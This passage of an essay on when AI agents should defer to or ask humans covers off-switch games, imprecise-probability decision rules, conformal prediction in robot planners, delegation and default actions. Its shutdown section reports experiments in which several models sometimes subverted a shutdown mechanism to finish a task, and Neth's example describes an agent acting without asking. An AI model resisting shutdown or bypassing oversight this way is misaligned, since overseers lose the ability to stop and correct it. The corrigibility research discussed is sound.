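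These reversals come from a conflict between two values, space and records, rather than from mistakes, since the client never reverses a choice when one option is better for both. An agent that assumes a single utility function will interpret them as mistakes and conclude that the client really prefers deletion but chooses wrongly 16 per cent of the time. By Proposition 1, if the agent is certain of this interpretation, it will never defer, so the client loses their say in the decision.

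The paper's solution is to let people report that options are incomparable, and to have the agent learn several utility functions. In one demonstration, a model recovered the shape of two hidden utility functions from 100 choices among 60 options. Proposition 5 restores the earlier result that nothing beats deferral when the human is rational. The paper also predicts that such an agent will defer more often, because several utilities are harder to estimate than one.

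Benavoli and colleagues note that the restored result applies only when one option is better on every utility. The game assumes that a client who can't compare the new option with the status quo keeps the status quo. Suppose the new option's advantage has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 on each of two utilities, independently. Acting immediately gains an average of 1 on each utility, while deferring gains about 0.91, because the client approves the option only when it is better on both, and so turns down options that are much better on one and slightly worse on the other. Acting is therefore better than deferring in this example, even though the client is rational.

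The second row of the table needs the same restriction. If the client effectively tosses a coin between deletion and keeping, deferral averages 0.5 for space and 0.5 for records. Neither deletion nor keeping is better on both, so no other option beats deferral.

### Misleading answers

Neth objects that the off-switch argument depends on the agent valuing information. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes an agent foreseeably worse off, but his proof assumes that the agent maximises expected value and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. The theorem does not always cover agents with imprecise probabilities, and Neth notes that ambiguity aversion can lead them to avoid information. Avoiding information is more of a problem for maximin than for E-admissibility or maximality, as Seidenfeld's coin example showed.

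Neth also doubts that any real agent could be certain of updating correctly. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable, and any chance of failing to do it means the agent should refuse information in some situations. Benavoli and colleagues reply that approximate updating is still better than ignoring uncertainty. This is a reasonable engineering answer, but it doesn't restore the guarantee.

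Another of Neth's objections applies even to a perfect Bayesian. In the version of the hotel example where Rob is 90 per cent sure that Alice would like the hotel, suppose her answer is misleading with probability *ε*, because Rob mishears her or she is deceiving herself. The hotel is worth 45 on average if she likes it and −5 if she doesn't. Asking is worth 0.9 × 45 × (1 − *ε*) − 0.1 × 5 × *ε*, or 40.5 − 41*ε*. Booking without asking is worth 40, so it is better when *ε* exceeds about 1.2 per cent.

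This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because an agent that defers has to do what the human says, while an agent that learns can still decide for itself. If Rob could hear Alice's answer and then decide, hearing it would never make Rob worse off. But with an error rate of 2 per cent, Rob would book the hotel whatever Alice said, which would be little or no improvement for Alice.

With a credal set, Rob is required to ask in fewer cases. Suppose the probability that Alice likes the hotel lies between 0.8 and 0.95, and the error rate is 2 per cent. Asking is better than booking by 0.26 if the probability is 0.8 and worse by 0.61 if it is 0.95, so both rules permit Rob to book without asking. They would require him to ask only if the error rate were below about 0.6 per cent.

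Benavoli and colleagues prove that a human gains nothing by lying to an agent that is trying to maximise the human's own payoff. The proof covers strategic lies, but not slips or self-deception. Their model does include random errors, and when the human can make them, deferral is optimal only for some of the agent's beliefs. This supports Neth's main point, which is that the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying the right reward function, but once humans can err, designers have to give the agent the right prior beliefs instead, and that may be just as hard. In Neth's example, an agent is so confident in a plan to stop climate change that it goes ahead without asking and turns the sky permanently orange.

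### What the human knows

Accuracy also depends on what the human can see. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study cases where the human and the AI have different information in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In one case, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the deletion code is the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

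| Operating system | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. Even though both parties are rational and want the same thing, the best policy is for the assistant to run older code without asking and ask only about newer code, which raises the average to 1.75.

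If the assistant could say which code it had, the human would approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2. So the value of asking depends on how much the agent can explain when it asks. Garber and colleagues prove that if either party can communicate everything it observes, the other can make all the decisions. But they also found cases where giving the human more information, giving the assistant less, or adding a limited channel of communication leads the assistant to defer less often in optimal play.

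They also assume that human feedback has no cost. Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results of the original game need this assumption, which will rarely hold when the client is busy. In the file example with an accuracy of 0.9, the guarantee that the agent must ask holds only if the cost is below 0.15.

### A strict priority for shutdown

In these results, whether an agent defers depends on a calculation that can favour acting alone. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes treating explicit instructions to shut down differently. It cites experiments by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish in which Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

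A designer could give the agent a bonus for obeying the instruction, but the bonus would have to exceed anything the agent could gain by disobeying. Those gains add up over many tasks, so any fixed bonus could eventually be too small. An infinite bonus would make all obedient actions equally good, so the agent could no longer tell good work from bad. The paper therefore recommends a *lexicographic* utility, which ranks actions first by whether they comply with the instruction and uses task value only to break ties.

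This makes compliance a duty, whatever the agent believes about the client's values. It works for shutdown because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for the consequences, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. The paper acknowledges that vaguer priorities cause trouble. An agent with a strict rule against killing might refuse to drive, since every journey risks a fatal accident. A strict priority for asking would have a similar flaw, because the agent would have to ask about every file.

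### When a human should delegate

The client, in turn, has to decide when to let the agent act without asking. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) analyses this as a choice by a *principal*, the person who delegates.

Herrmann and colleagues begin with a principal who would let the agent make any decision. Dorst and colleagues showed in 2021 that if the two share values, this is rational exactly when the principal has *total trust* in the agent. Total trust means that on learning that the agent expects some quantity to be at least *t*, the principal also expects it to be at least *t*. If their values may differ, Herrmann and colleagues prove that the standard is close to perfect alignment. On learning the agent's beliefs and values, the principal must come to agree with its preferences between actions.

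Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less. Suppose the principal will be offered a bet on rain at an unknown price and has no idea whether it will rain. The agent gives rain a probability of 0.6 when it is going to rain and 0.4 when it isn't. The principal thinks the agent is far too unsure, and would disagree with some of its choices after learning the agent's probability. Even so, delegating is never worse than deciding alone, and is better when the price is between 0.4 and 0.6.

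An agent may also have access to better opportunities, which the paper calls greater *reach*. In one example, two people have the same beliefs and values, but one can choose from three gambles and the other from those three plus two better ones. If each gamble is equally likely to come up, the first person earns an average of about 0.67 and the second 1.9. The first should delegate to the second, even for a fee of up to about 1.2.

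The paper's example of a misaligned expert is less convincing. A box contains −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars, with equal probability. Alice would leave it closed because its average value is negative. Bob is more risk-averse but learns one amount that the box doesn't contain. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should let Bob decide, even for a fee of 50 dollars. But with these amounts, Bob's choices earn her at most about 23 dollars on average before the fee, so she should delegate only if he charges less than that. An agent with somewhat different values can still be worth using at the right price, so the general point holds.

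Herrmann and colleagues assume that both parties maximise expected value. If the agent uses E-admissibility or maximality instead, the principal also needs to know how it chooses among the permitted actions. For example, when *v* is below 0.75, both rules permit the agent either to keep the files or to delete them, and a client who wants the records gets 1 if the agent keeps them and 0 if it deletes them.

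## Asking whenever more than one action remains

A designer could have the agent find its permissible set, act if the set contains one action, and otherwise ask a human. This design needs no rule for choosing among permissible actions. It also doesn't calculate the value of asking, so nobody has to estimate the human's accuracy or the loss from a delay.

In the file example, the agent would ask every time, since deleting and keeping the files are both permissible at any interval width above zero. It would ask whether the interval runs from 0.499 to 0.501 or from 0.01 to 0.99, however low the value of asking. Even if a long delay reduced that value to 0.3, the agent would still ask, although the archive is worth 0.4 under every distribution.

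The agent may also fail to ask when it should. If the interval runs from 0.55 to 0.75, deletion is the only permissible action, so the agent deletes the files. Deleting them is worth at most 0.75, so asking, which was worth 0.8 in the earlier example, would be better under every distribution. An agent that weighed asking as one of its options would avoid both mistakes.

### KnowNo

Robotics researchers have built systems on the same plan, but with a different kind of set. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced an early one called KnowNo. In their example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The robot goes through four steps:

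1. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, then proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. KnowNo adds option E, for a step that is not on the list.
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it gives each letter is that option's score. Scoring whole sentences would work badly, because the probability of a sentence depends heavily on its length.
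3. The robot keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold. These options form the *prediction set*.
4. If the set contains one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the set to a human, who picks the right option or, if it is missing, stops the robot.

The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns unreliable scores into sets with a known error rate. The designers collect 400 scenarios, label the right option in each, and record how far that option's score falls below 1. To get a failure rate of 15 per cent, they sort the 400 shortfalls and take the 341st smallest. If that shortfall is 0.8, the threshold is 0.2. The shortfall in a new scenario from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking, so the right option has a probability of at least 341/401, or just over 85 per cent, of reaching the threshold.

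This reasoning works no matter how poor the scores are. The 85 per cent is an average over the calibration sets that the designers might have collected, so Ren and colleagues adjust the threshold to be 99 per cent sure that the rate holds for the set they have. For tasks with several steps, they calibrate on the lowest score that the right option receives at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

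The robot then completes at least 85 per cent of new tasks, provided that the human answers correctly, the robot can carry out the chosen step, the scene description is accurate, and the new tasks resemble the calibration scenarios.

Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo needed 10 to 24 per cent less help than the methods they compared it with. One of those methods adds options in order of score until their total score reaches a target. In an office kitchen, the robot asked for help in 67 per cent of trials with KnowNo and 81 per cent with this method, and it chose the right plan 87 per cent of the time with either. A robot that never asked chose the right plan 62 per cent of the time.

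These trials used PaLM-2L, a language model that is now long out of date. Ren and colleagues also tested the planner with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E regardless of their content. KnowNo still met its target, but it asked for help in 86 per cent of cases. The guarantee limits only the failure rate, so a robot with a poor model can meet it by asking more often.

### Prediction sets and permissible sets

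A conformal prediction set contains the answers that might be right, while an E-admissible set contains the actions that are best under at least one distribution in the credal set. KnowNo builds its prediction set from a single list of scores and a threshold, without accounting for how bad each mistake would be. E-admissibility uses many distributions together with the payoffs, and has no threshold.

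The difference matters for the risky action from earlier, which is worth 1 if a good hypothesis is true and −10 if a bad one is. Suppose a model scores the good hypothesis 0.85 and the bad one 0.15, and the threshold for the prediction set is 0.2. The set then contains only the good hypothesis, so a robot that relied on it would take the risky action without asking. If 0.85 were the agent's exact probability, the action would have an expected value of −0.65 and would not be E-admissible.

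The robot can also ask when only one action is E-admissible. If the scores for the client's two possible wishes are 0.6 and 0.4, both wishes are in the prediction set, so the robot asks. For an agent with an exact probability of 0.6, the E-admissible action is deleting the files.

Conformal prediction also comes with a guarantee about frequencies, which E-admissibility lacks. If a credal set leaves out the truth, the rule does not limit how often the agent will be wrong. But Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, warn that applied researchers sometimes misread the conformal guarantee, which holds on average over many cases, not for each individual set. A robot's sets could contain the right option for 95 per cent of ordinary requests and only 45 per cent of unusual ones, and still average 85 per cent if a fifth of requests are unusual.

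A prediction set also doesn't show which of its members are more credible. Hullman and colleagues cite a finding by Kiyani and colleagues that such sets are optimal for people who want to make the worst case as good as possible, which corresponds to a pessimism weight of 1 in the terms used here.

### Asking only when the best actions differ

KnowNo may ask a question whose answer makes no difference to what the robot should do. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) presents a method, RCIP, that avoids this. In one example, a robot holding a carrot has to work out how a person sorts items into three bins.

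A prediction model scores several descriptions of what the person intends. The robot keeps the intents that score above a threshold, finds the best action for each, and compares these actions. If the plausible intents are "vegetables" and "produce", the carrot goes into the same bin either way, so the robot doesn't ask. If "orange things" is also plausible, the best actions differ, and the robot asks the person which intent is right. It then takes the best action for that intent.

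This is almost the same as E-admissibility with a credal set of pure hypotheses, one for each plausible intent. It has the same drawback of ruling out archiving when it is worth 0.6 under both hypotheses about the client, so the robot would ask even if asking were worth less than 0.6. The robot can also still take a risky action without asking if the score of the bad hypothesis falls below the threshold.

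Lidard and colleagues tested RCIP in a simulation where two cars had to pass through narrow hallways, and the robot car did not know which of five hallways the human driver had chosen. RCIP asked for help in 27 per cent of trials and KnowNo in 58 per cent, with success rates of 86 and 87 per cent. Comparing actions may not explain the whole difference, because RCIP can also adjust how the prediction model spreads its scores, which KnowNo leaves fixed.

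Someone has to set at least one number in each of these designs:

| Design | The agent asks when | A person sets |
|---|---|---|
| Permissible set | more than one action is permissible | the width of the credal set |
| KnowNo | more than one option reaches the threshold | the acceptable failure rate |
| RCIP | plausible intents lead to different actions | the acceptable rate of errors and, optionally, of questions |

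Ren and colleagues used a failure rate of 15 per cent in some experiments and 25 per cent in others. Calibration then gives the threshold. With RCIP, calibration searches 10,000 combinations of a threshold and a prediction model setting for ones that keep errors and questions within their limits. There may be none, since a poor prediction model can't keep both low.

The limit on questions is also looser in tasks with several steps, because a wrong action can lead to situations unlike those in the calibration data. Limits of 15 per cent for errors and 30 per cent for questions then guarantee only that the robot asks in at most 45 per cent of tasks.

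Designers can test whether a robot meets a failure rate of 15 per cent, which they could not do with a pessimism weight. But the tests don't show whether 15 per cent is acceptable. It might be acceptable for sorting toys but not for putting metal bowls in a microwave.

### Later systems

Newer systems have extended the approach and reduced the number of questions. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) applies it to teams. Five robots with ten possible actions each have 100,000 joint actions, which is too many to score, so the robots choose one after another, each with its own prediction set. If a robot is unsure, the team tries a different order, and it asks a person after a fixed number of failed attempts. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to produce smaller prediction sets, so the robot needs less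 help.

KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out any step it chooses. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops this assumption. The robot generates ten possible movements and predicts the result of each, and a model describes each result in words. A second model scores how well each description fits the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. The robot acts if the prediction set contains a single movement, and asks a question if it contains several options. If the set contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to guide its arm and learns from the correction.

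Yuan and colleagues explain that overconfident models make the robot ask unnecessary questions, because conformal prediction compensates for their bad scores with larger sets. To fix this, they have the model first list what the user might mean, with a probability for each meaning, and then judge every result under each meaning. When a user asks for a block to go in the hole on their dominant-hand side, the model then allows for a left-handed user even if all ten movements go to the right.

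With the new method, people had to intervene in 6 per cent of steps on average when the robot placed a cup, counting each clarifying question as one step. They intervened in 10 per cent of steps when a person watched and stepped in at will, and in 16 per cent when the robot asked for help whenever an ensemble of policies disagreed too much. When the robot inserted a block, however, the new method needed intervention in 5 per cent of steps, only slightly less than the 6 per cent when a person watched.

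*Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) includes a conformal policy, whose risk level the experimenters choose by hand, and a policy based on comparing the information from a question with the burden of asking it. The second policy treats asking as one option among others. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, lists work that separates ambiguous tasks from difficult ones. This distinction matters for deciding whom to ask, because users can say which bowl they meant but may not know the answer to a hard problem.

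### How well people choose from a set

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the human always picks the right option from the set. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested how well people choose, using a preregistered randomised trial with 450 paid participants.

The participants identified an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, the emotion in a Reddit comment, or the kind of thing a name referred to. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set whose size varied with the model's uncertainty. Both kinds of set contained the right answer about equally often. The effects in the table are differences in average accuracy, measured in standard deviations.

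| Task | Average size of conformal set | Effect compared with no help | Effect compared with three answers | Accuracy of model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 83.3% |
| Emotions | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 67.2% |
| Names | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 91.1% |

All six effects were statistically significant. In the emotion task, people were right 59.1 per cent of the time with conformal sets and 55.4 per cent with three answers. Conformal sets made people clearly faster only in the name task. In both the emotion and name tasks, the model alone was more accurate than the people it was helping.

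Conformal sets helped most when they contained a single answer, and people were less accurate when the sets were larger. Participants without help also did worse on the items for which the model produced large sets, so the same cases seem to be hard for both people and models. This is a problem for any design that consults people only when the set is large, though probably a less serious one when the question is what the user wants, since users usually know what they meant.

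People also use prediction sets in different ways. Hullman and colleagues describe earlier studies in which some participants decided on an answer first and then checked whether it was in the set, while others considered only the options in the set. Clinicians used sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous. Because the set doesn't rank its members, there is no single correct way to use it. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) has several experts choose from a set and derives a minimum accuracy for the combined system.

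### How often an agent has to ask

A guarantee about the average task is not enough when one mistake could be irreparable. A robot that fails in 1 per cent of tasks has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure, if failures are independent.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies whether an agent can keep its total risk low while asking less and less often. At each step the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each step's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is the overall probability of avoiding it. Regret is the mentor's overall probability minus the agent's.

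The agent can learn from similar situations. If the mentor's action was safe in one situation, the extra risk of taking it in a similar one is at most proportional to the distance between the two situations. Plaut and colleagues call this property *local generalization*.

The paper's first theorem is that if the share of steps at which the agent asks falls to zero as the number of steps grows, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor would certainly avoid one.

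The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. Each has its own safe action, and knowing the safe action in one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections never receive a question, so the agent has to guess there and is wrong half the time. If each wrong guess carries an average catastrophe risk of only 1 in 40,000, about 450,000 wrong guesses still leave only about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

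This argument requires that the mentor's policy could follow any pattern. The second theorem instead assumes that the policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains every possible assignment of two actions. If it is finite, and the situations are not too concentrated in a few places, both the regret and the rate of asking can approach zero. The same holds when an adversary chooses the situations, if a stricter measure, the *Littlestone dimension*, is finite.

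The algorithm that achieves this is fairly simple:

- It gives each candidate policy a weight, and lowers the weight of any policy that disagrees with the mentor's answers.
- It sometimes asks at random, to keep the weights up to date.
- Otherwise it picks a policy at random according to the weights and follows it, but asks first if the present situation is too far from every recorded one in which the mentor took the proposed action.

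The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the damage that each one can do.

The rate of asking may fall very slowly. Apart from logarithmic factors and the spread of the situations, the bound on the share of steps with a question is proportional to *T* to the power −1/(4*n* + 2), where *T* is the number of steps and *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Halving the bound takes 64 times as many steps when *n* = 1, and about 4.4 trillion times as many when *n* = 10.

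These results support asking about every new client when a mistake would be irreparable and clients' wishes follow no pattern the agent could learn. If there is such a pattern, the agent can gradually ask less, but only if it uses the answers to update its interval instead of keeping the same one for every client.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor in the same sequence of situations, so it does not account for bad actions that lead to worse situations later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to Markov decision processes where some moves are irreversible. The agent has a single attempt and must earn a high reward as well as avoid disaster.

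A choice between two unknown actions illustrates the difficulty. One leads permanently to "Heaven", where rewards are high, and the other permanently to "Hell", where they are low. The agent can't find out which is which by trying them, but a mentor can show it the right one. Regret is now the total reward the mentor would collect from the same starting point minus the agent's total. An agent that ends up in Hell therefore has high regret even if it collects as much reward as it can there.

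The paper's central step is to show that if an algorithm's regret in the catastrophe model, summed over steps, is guaranteed to be at most *r*, its regret in the new setting is at most (*T* + 1)*r*. Since *r* approaches zero as *T* grows, the average regret per step does too. The final theorem shows that total regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than *T*, even with infinitely many possible situations. The bound on questions is also better than before. In ten dimensions, halving the rate of asking now takes about 4 million times as many steps, instead of 4.4 trillion.

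That is still far too slow for most uses, and the paper says the algorithm is not ready for practice. One of its steps requires a lot of computation, and the agent needs a perfect measure of how far a new situation is from earlier ones. Data collected before deployment could considerably reduce the number of questions.

Much of the earlier work on asking for help used Bayesian inference, which requires the true environment, or something close to it, to be among the agent's hypotheses. The new approach avoids this requirement but relies heavily on recognising unfamiliar situations. The robot whose designer never thought of lava would be safe only if it recognised that lava was unlike grass and dirt. It would also need a mentor who knew what to do about lava and always answered. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that a mentor may not always be available.

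## Default actions when nobody answers

An agent that asks for help also needs a *default action* for when its rule permits several actions and nobody replies. The best-developed account of defaults comes from economics. In *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, Bewley (2002) proposed that people have a *status quo* and leave it only for an alternative with a higher expected value under every distribution they admit. Bewley called this *inertia* and used it to explain why investors pass up unfamiliar opportunities and why people who disagree about an event rarely bet on it.

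Inertia is an extra assumption and doesn't follow from having incomparable options. Bewley describes it as consistent with rationality, but accepts that it would be equally rational to move to an option that is incomparable with the status quo. Without inertia, choices between incomparable options would be arbitrary.

### The label decides

In the file example, none of the three actions beats another at every probability *p* from 0.25 to 0.75, so an agent with inertia stays with the action its designer labelled the default. The table shows how large a bonus another action would need before the agent switched to it.

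| Default | What the agent does | Bonus needed to switch to deletion | Bonus needed to switch to keeping | Bonus needed to switch to the archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | deletes | – | more than 0.5 | more than 0.35 |
| Keeping | keeps | more than 0.5 | – | more than 0.35 |
| Archive | archives | more than 0.15 | more than 0.15 | – |

Three agents with the same beliefs and payoffs can therefore take three different actions. Bewley accepts that two people with identical preferences may settle on different plans, and that neither will want to switch to the other's.

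The bonuses shrink as the interval narrows. If *p* lies between 0.45 and 0.55, deletion and keeping are both worth at least 0.45, so an agent whose default is the archive will abandon that default. But it can't use inertia to choose between deletion and keeping, because they are still incomparable with each other, so it needs a selection rule even though it has a default.

Inertia fits maximality better than it fits E-admissibility. An agent with inertia leaves its default exactly when some single alternative is better under every distribution, and maximality rules out an action under the same condition. The archive is maximal but not E-admissible, so a designer who uses E-admissibility and wants the archive as a fallback has to exempt it from the rule.

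### What counts as the status quo

Bewley gives three versions of inertia, which differ in what counts as the status quo. In one, the status quo is the plan the agent already had when a new option unexpectedly appeared. The agent changes its plan only if the new plan is better under every distribution, and the new plan then becomes the status quo.

This version protects the agent from the money pump described earlier. An agent that has scheduled a deletion with a small electricity saving won't switch to keeping the files, so nobody can then get it to switch to a deletion without the saving. Any series of switches it accepts improves its position under every distribution, so it can never end up with something worse than it started with.

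In another version, the agent foresees the new options, and the status quo is not to use them. Bewley proves that if the new options are independent of one another and of everything else the agent is doing, it can always find an unbeaten plan that respects inertia. Elga's two bets show why the proof needs such a condition. Both bets depend on the same proposition, and an agent whose default is not to bet will refuse both and miss the sure gain.

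The third version is for agents that cannot plan for everything. Bewley defends it mainly because it simplifies life by reducing how often people change their plans, but also gives an example of how it can leave someone worse off. A borrower will earn 3 in a bad state and 5 in a good one, and the bad state has a probability between one sixth and one third. Someone may later offer insurance that pays 2 in the bad state for every 1 given up in the good one, but the chance of this is small. A borrower who ignores this chance borrows 2 now. If the offer comes, inertia leads the borrower to refuse it, because at a probability of one sixth the insurance loses value. Yet borrowing slightly more at the start, and planning to buy a little insurance if it is offered, would have been better under every admitted probability, however unlikely the offer.

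For the same reason, an agent that knows its questions may go unanswered should allow for silence when it makes its plan, instead of adding a default afterwards.

### The cost of a safe default

Suppose the designer makes the archive the default because it seems safe. Each time the agent falls back on the archive, it gets 0.4 instead of the 0.5 expected from a coin toss between deletion and keeping. In Bewley's theory, people can choose plans at random, so the coin toss would displace the archive. Inertia would also make the agent follow the result of the toss. If the coin selects deletion, for example, neither keeping nor archiving is better across the whole interval, so the agent deletes.

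A designer may still have good reason to accept the loss, because the payoffs may be incomplete. For instance, they don't cover what happens if the client answers later. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the client eventually replies, and that the agent can then still delete or restore any files it has kept or archived. A correct result after a delay is worth 0.9. If the client never replies, the original payoffs apply.

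| Action | Value under first hypothesis | Value under second hypothesis | Range of expected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 1 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Keeping | 0.72 | 1 | 0.79 to 0.93 |
| Archive | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Coin toss between deletion and keeping | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.59 to 0.77 |

The archive now beats the coin toss under every distribution, and deletion is no longer permissible under either rule. The archive is better than keeping the files only when *p* is above about 0.71, so a designer who cares mostly about reversibility should probably make keeping them the default.

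When the designer can estimate figures like these, they belong in the payoffs, and the rules will then favour reversible actions without a label. A default is more useful against dangers that nobody can list. Suppose the files might be under a court order that no hypothesis in the credal set covers. If they are, deleting them is worth −10 and keeping them 1, as before, so the coin toss is worth −4.5. Assume that the archive is still worth 0.4. If the chance of such an order is above 2 per cent, the archive is a better choice than the coin toss, and it is reasonable to give up 0.1 for an action whose effects people understand.

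### Candidate defaults

Doing nothing is the obvious default, but it can mean several things. If a script will delete the client's files tonight unless someone cancels it, an agent that does nothing lets the script delete them. The table compares doing nothing with three other defaults.

| Default | In the file example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | leave the files and any scheduled jobs alone | events continue without the agent |
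| Continue the current plan | finish the task already under way | the plan may have been arbitrary or may be out of date |
| Follow a policy approved beforehand | for example, keep everything for 30 days, then archive it | the policy may not have foreseen the case |
| Shut down safely | undo any half-finished changes, then stop | someone or something has to take over |

In the off-switch game in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, "do nothing" means keeping the status quo, which is the action the human had already chosen. In the paper's customer-service example, an assistant advises an employee of an online shop who intends to refund a customer immediately. If the assistant does nothing, the shop pays the refund. In the version with shutdown instructions, the status quo also includes the human's latest instruction, so after an order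 to shut down, doing nothing means shutting down.

The game also builds Bewley's inertia into the behaviour of a human with several utility functions. A client who cares about both space and records would turn down a proposal to keep the files if they had planned to delete them, and vice versa. The outcome again depends on which option is labelled the default, but here the label comes from the client's own earlier choice. That is a much better source than the order of a designer's list, though the client may have chosen before learning something important.

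Approving a policy beforehand gives people time to deliberate about choices that the system will have to make quickly. Wang describes research by Bertsimas and colleagues on allocating donated livers in the United States. When a liver becomes available, nobody has time to debate how much regional fairness is worth in lives. The researchers simulated hundreds of possible policies, including one that ranks patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance, and recorded each policy's effect on total deaths, differences in access between regions, transport distance, and how sick the recipients were. They could eliminate policies that did worse than another on these measures, and left the choice among the rest to policy makers. The chosen policy then produces a single ranking of patients for each liver.

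Shutting down safely takes preparation too. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* notes that if no pilot or other operator is available to take over, the system needs a fail-safe state to enter, and the surrounding infrastructure must be able to handle the change. An agent that stops halfway through moving the client's files could leave them in neither the old location nor the new one.

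### When inaction is dangerous

A moving vehicle has no harmless way to do nothing. At 108 kilometres an hour a car covers 30 metres a second, so if a passenger needs five seconds to look up and decide, the car travels 150 metres before the answer comes. Wang points out that a self-driving car could face many hard choices, and handing them all to a human driver would create severe safety hazards and defeat the purpose of the car.

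Suppose there is an obstacle ahead, and it is uncertain how the car should weigh risks to its passengers against risks to people outside. Braking hard puts the passengers at risk from the traffic behind, and swerving endangers a cyclist. The first hypothesis gives extra weight to the passengers, and its probability is again between 0.25 and 0.75.

| Action | Value under first hypothesis | Value under second hypothesis | Range of expected values |
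|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Brake | −4 | −1 | −3.25 to −1.75 |
| Swerve | −1 | −4 | −3.25 to −1.75 |

Both rules permit braking and swerving and forbid continuing. If the designer has programmed the car to continue whenever more than one action remains and nobody answers, it will drive into the obstacle, because two actions remain and both are better than continuing. Bewley's inertia avoids this mistake because the agent abandons the status quo as soon as any alternative beats it under every distribution. A designer who adds a default to a set-valued rule should include the same check, although it doesn't settle whether the car should brake or swerve.

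A policy approved beforehand could settle that, for example by having the car brake in its lane whenever both actions are permissible. Existing autonomous vehicles already use something similar. According to Wang, they typically choose each stretch of their path by minimising a weighted sum of costs for safety, comfort, progress, position in the lane and energy use. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, which Wang calls a pragmatic choice, since nobody claims that the weights are a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk. The weights could still serve as a fallback if the people responsible for the car examined and approved them for that purpose.

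A safe shutdown takes longer. Stopping in a motorway lane could cause another accident, so the car has to find a place to pull over and drive there. It also needs a default for the choices it makes on the way.

### Are defaults principled?

In an online forum discussion of maximality, one critic objected that default actions, permissibility and gaps in preference all seem unprincipled, and that it is unclear what they would mean in practice. A defender replied that maximality does not refer to default actions. The defender argued that an agent should strictly prefer one action to another only if the agent's justified beliefs imply that the first will do better, and that an action is permissible if the agent has found no reason to rule it out. The agent can then look for further principles to narrow the set, and pick from whatever is left.

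The critic said defaults came up because people who try to turn the rule into a complete procedure often need one. For instance, an agent might have a prior probability for each of its actions and take the permissible action with the highest. The critic also doubted that gaps in preference are needed at all. Someone moving abroad who can take either a Fabergé egg or a wedding album may be content to toss a coin, even after remembering that the egg has ten dollars inside. The critic thought this could simply be a sensible policy for saving time on difficult comparisons, and that an agent that maximises expected value could adopt it too.

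The defender is right that neither maximality nor E-admissibility refers to a default. But an agent still has to do something, as the critic says, and Bewley acknowledges this by describing inertia as an extra assumption. How principled a default is depends on the reason for choosing it. Choosing the action with the highest prior probability would make an agent's most common behaviour its default, and that behaviour may be common for reasons unrelated to safety. If a designer has the agent keep the files by default because the client can still have them deleted later, the client can check that reason and disagree with it.
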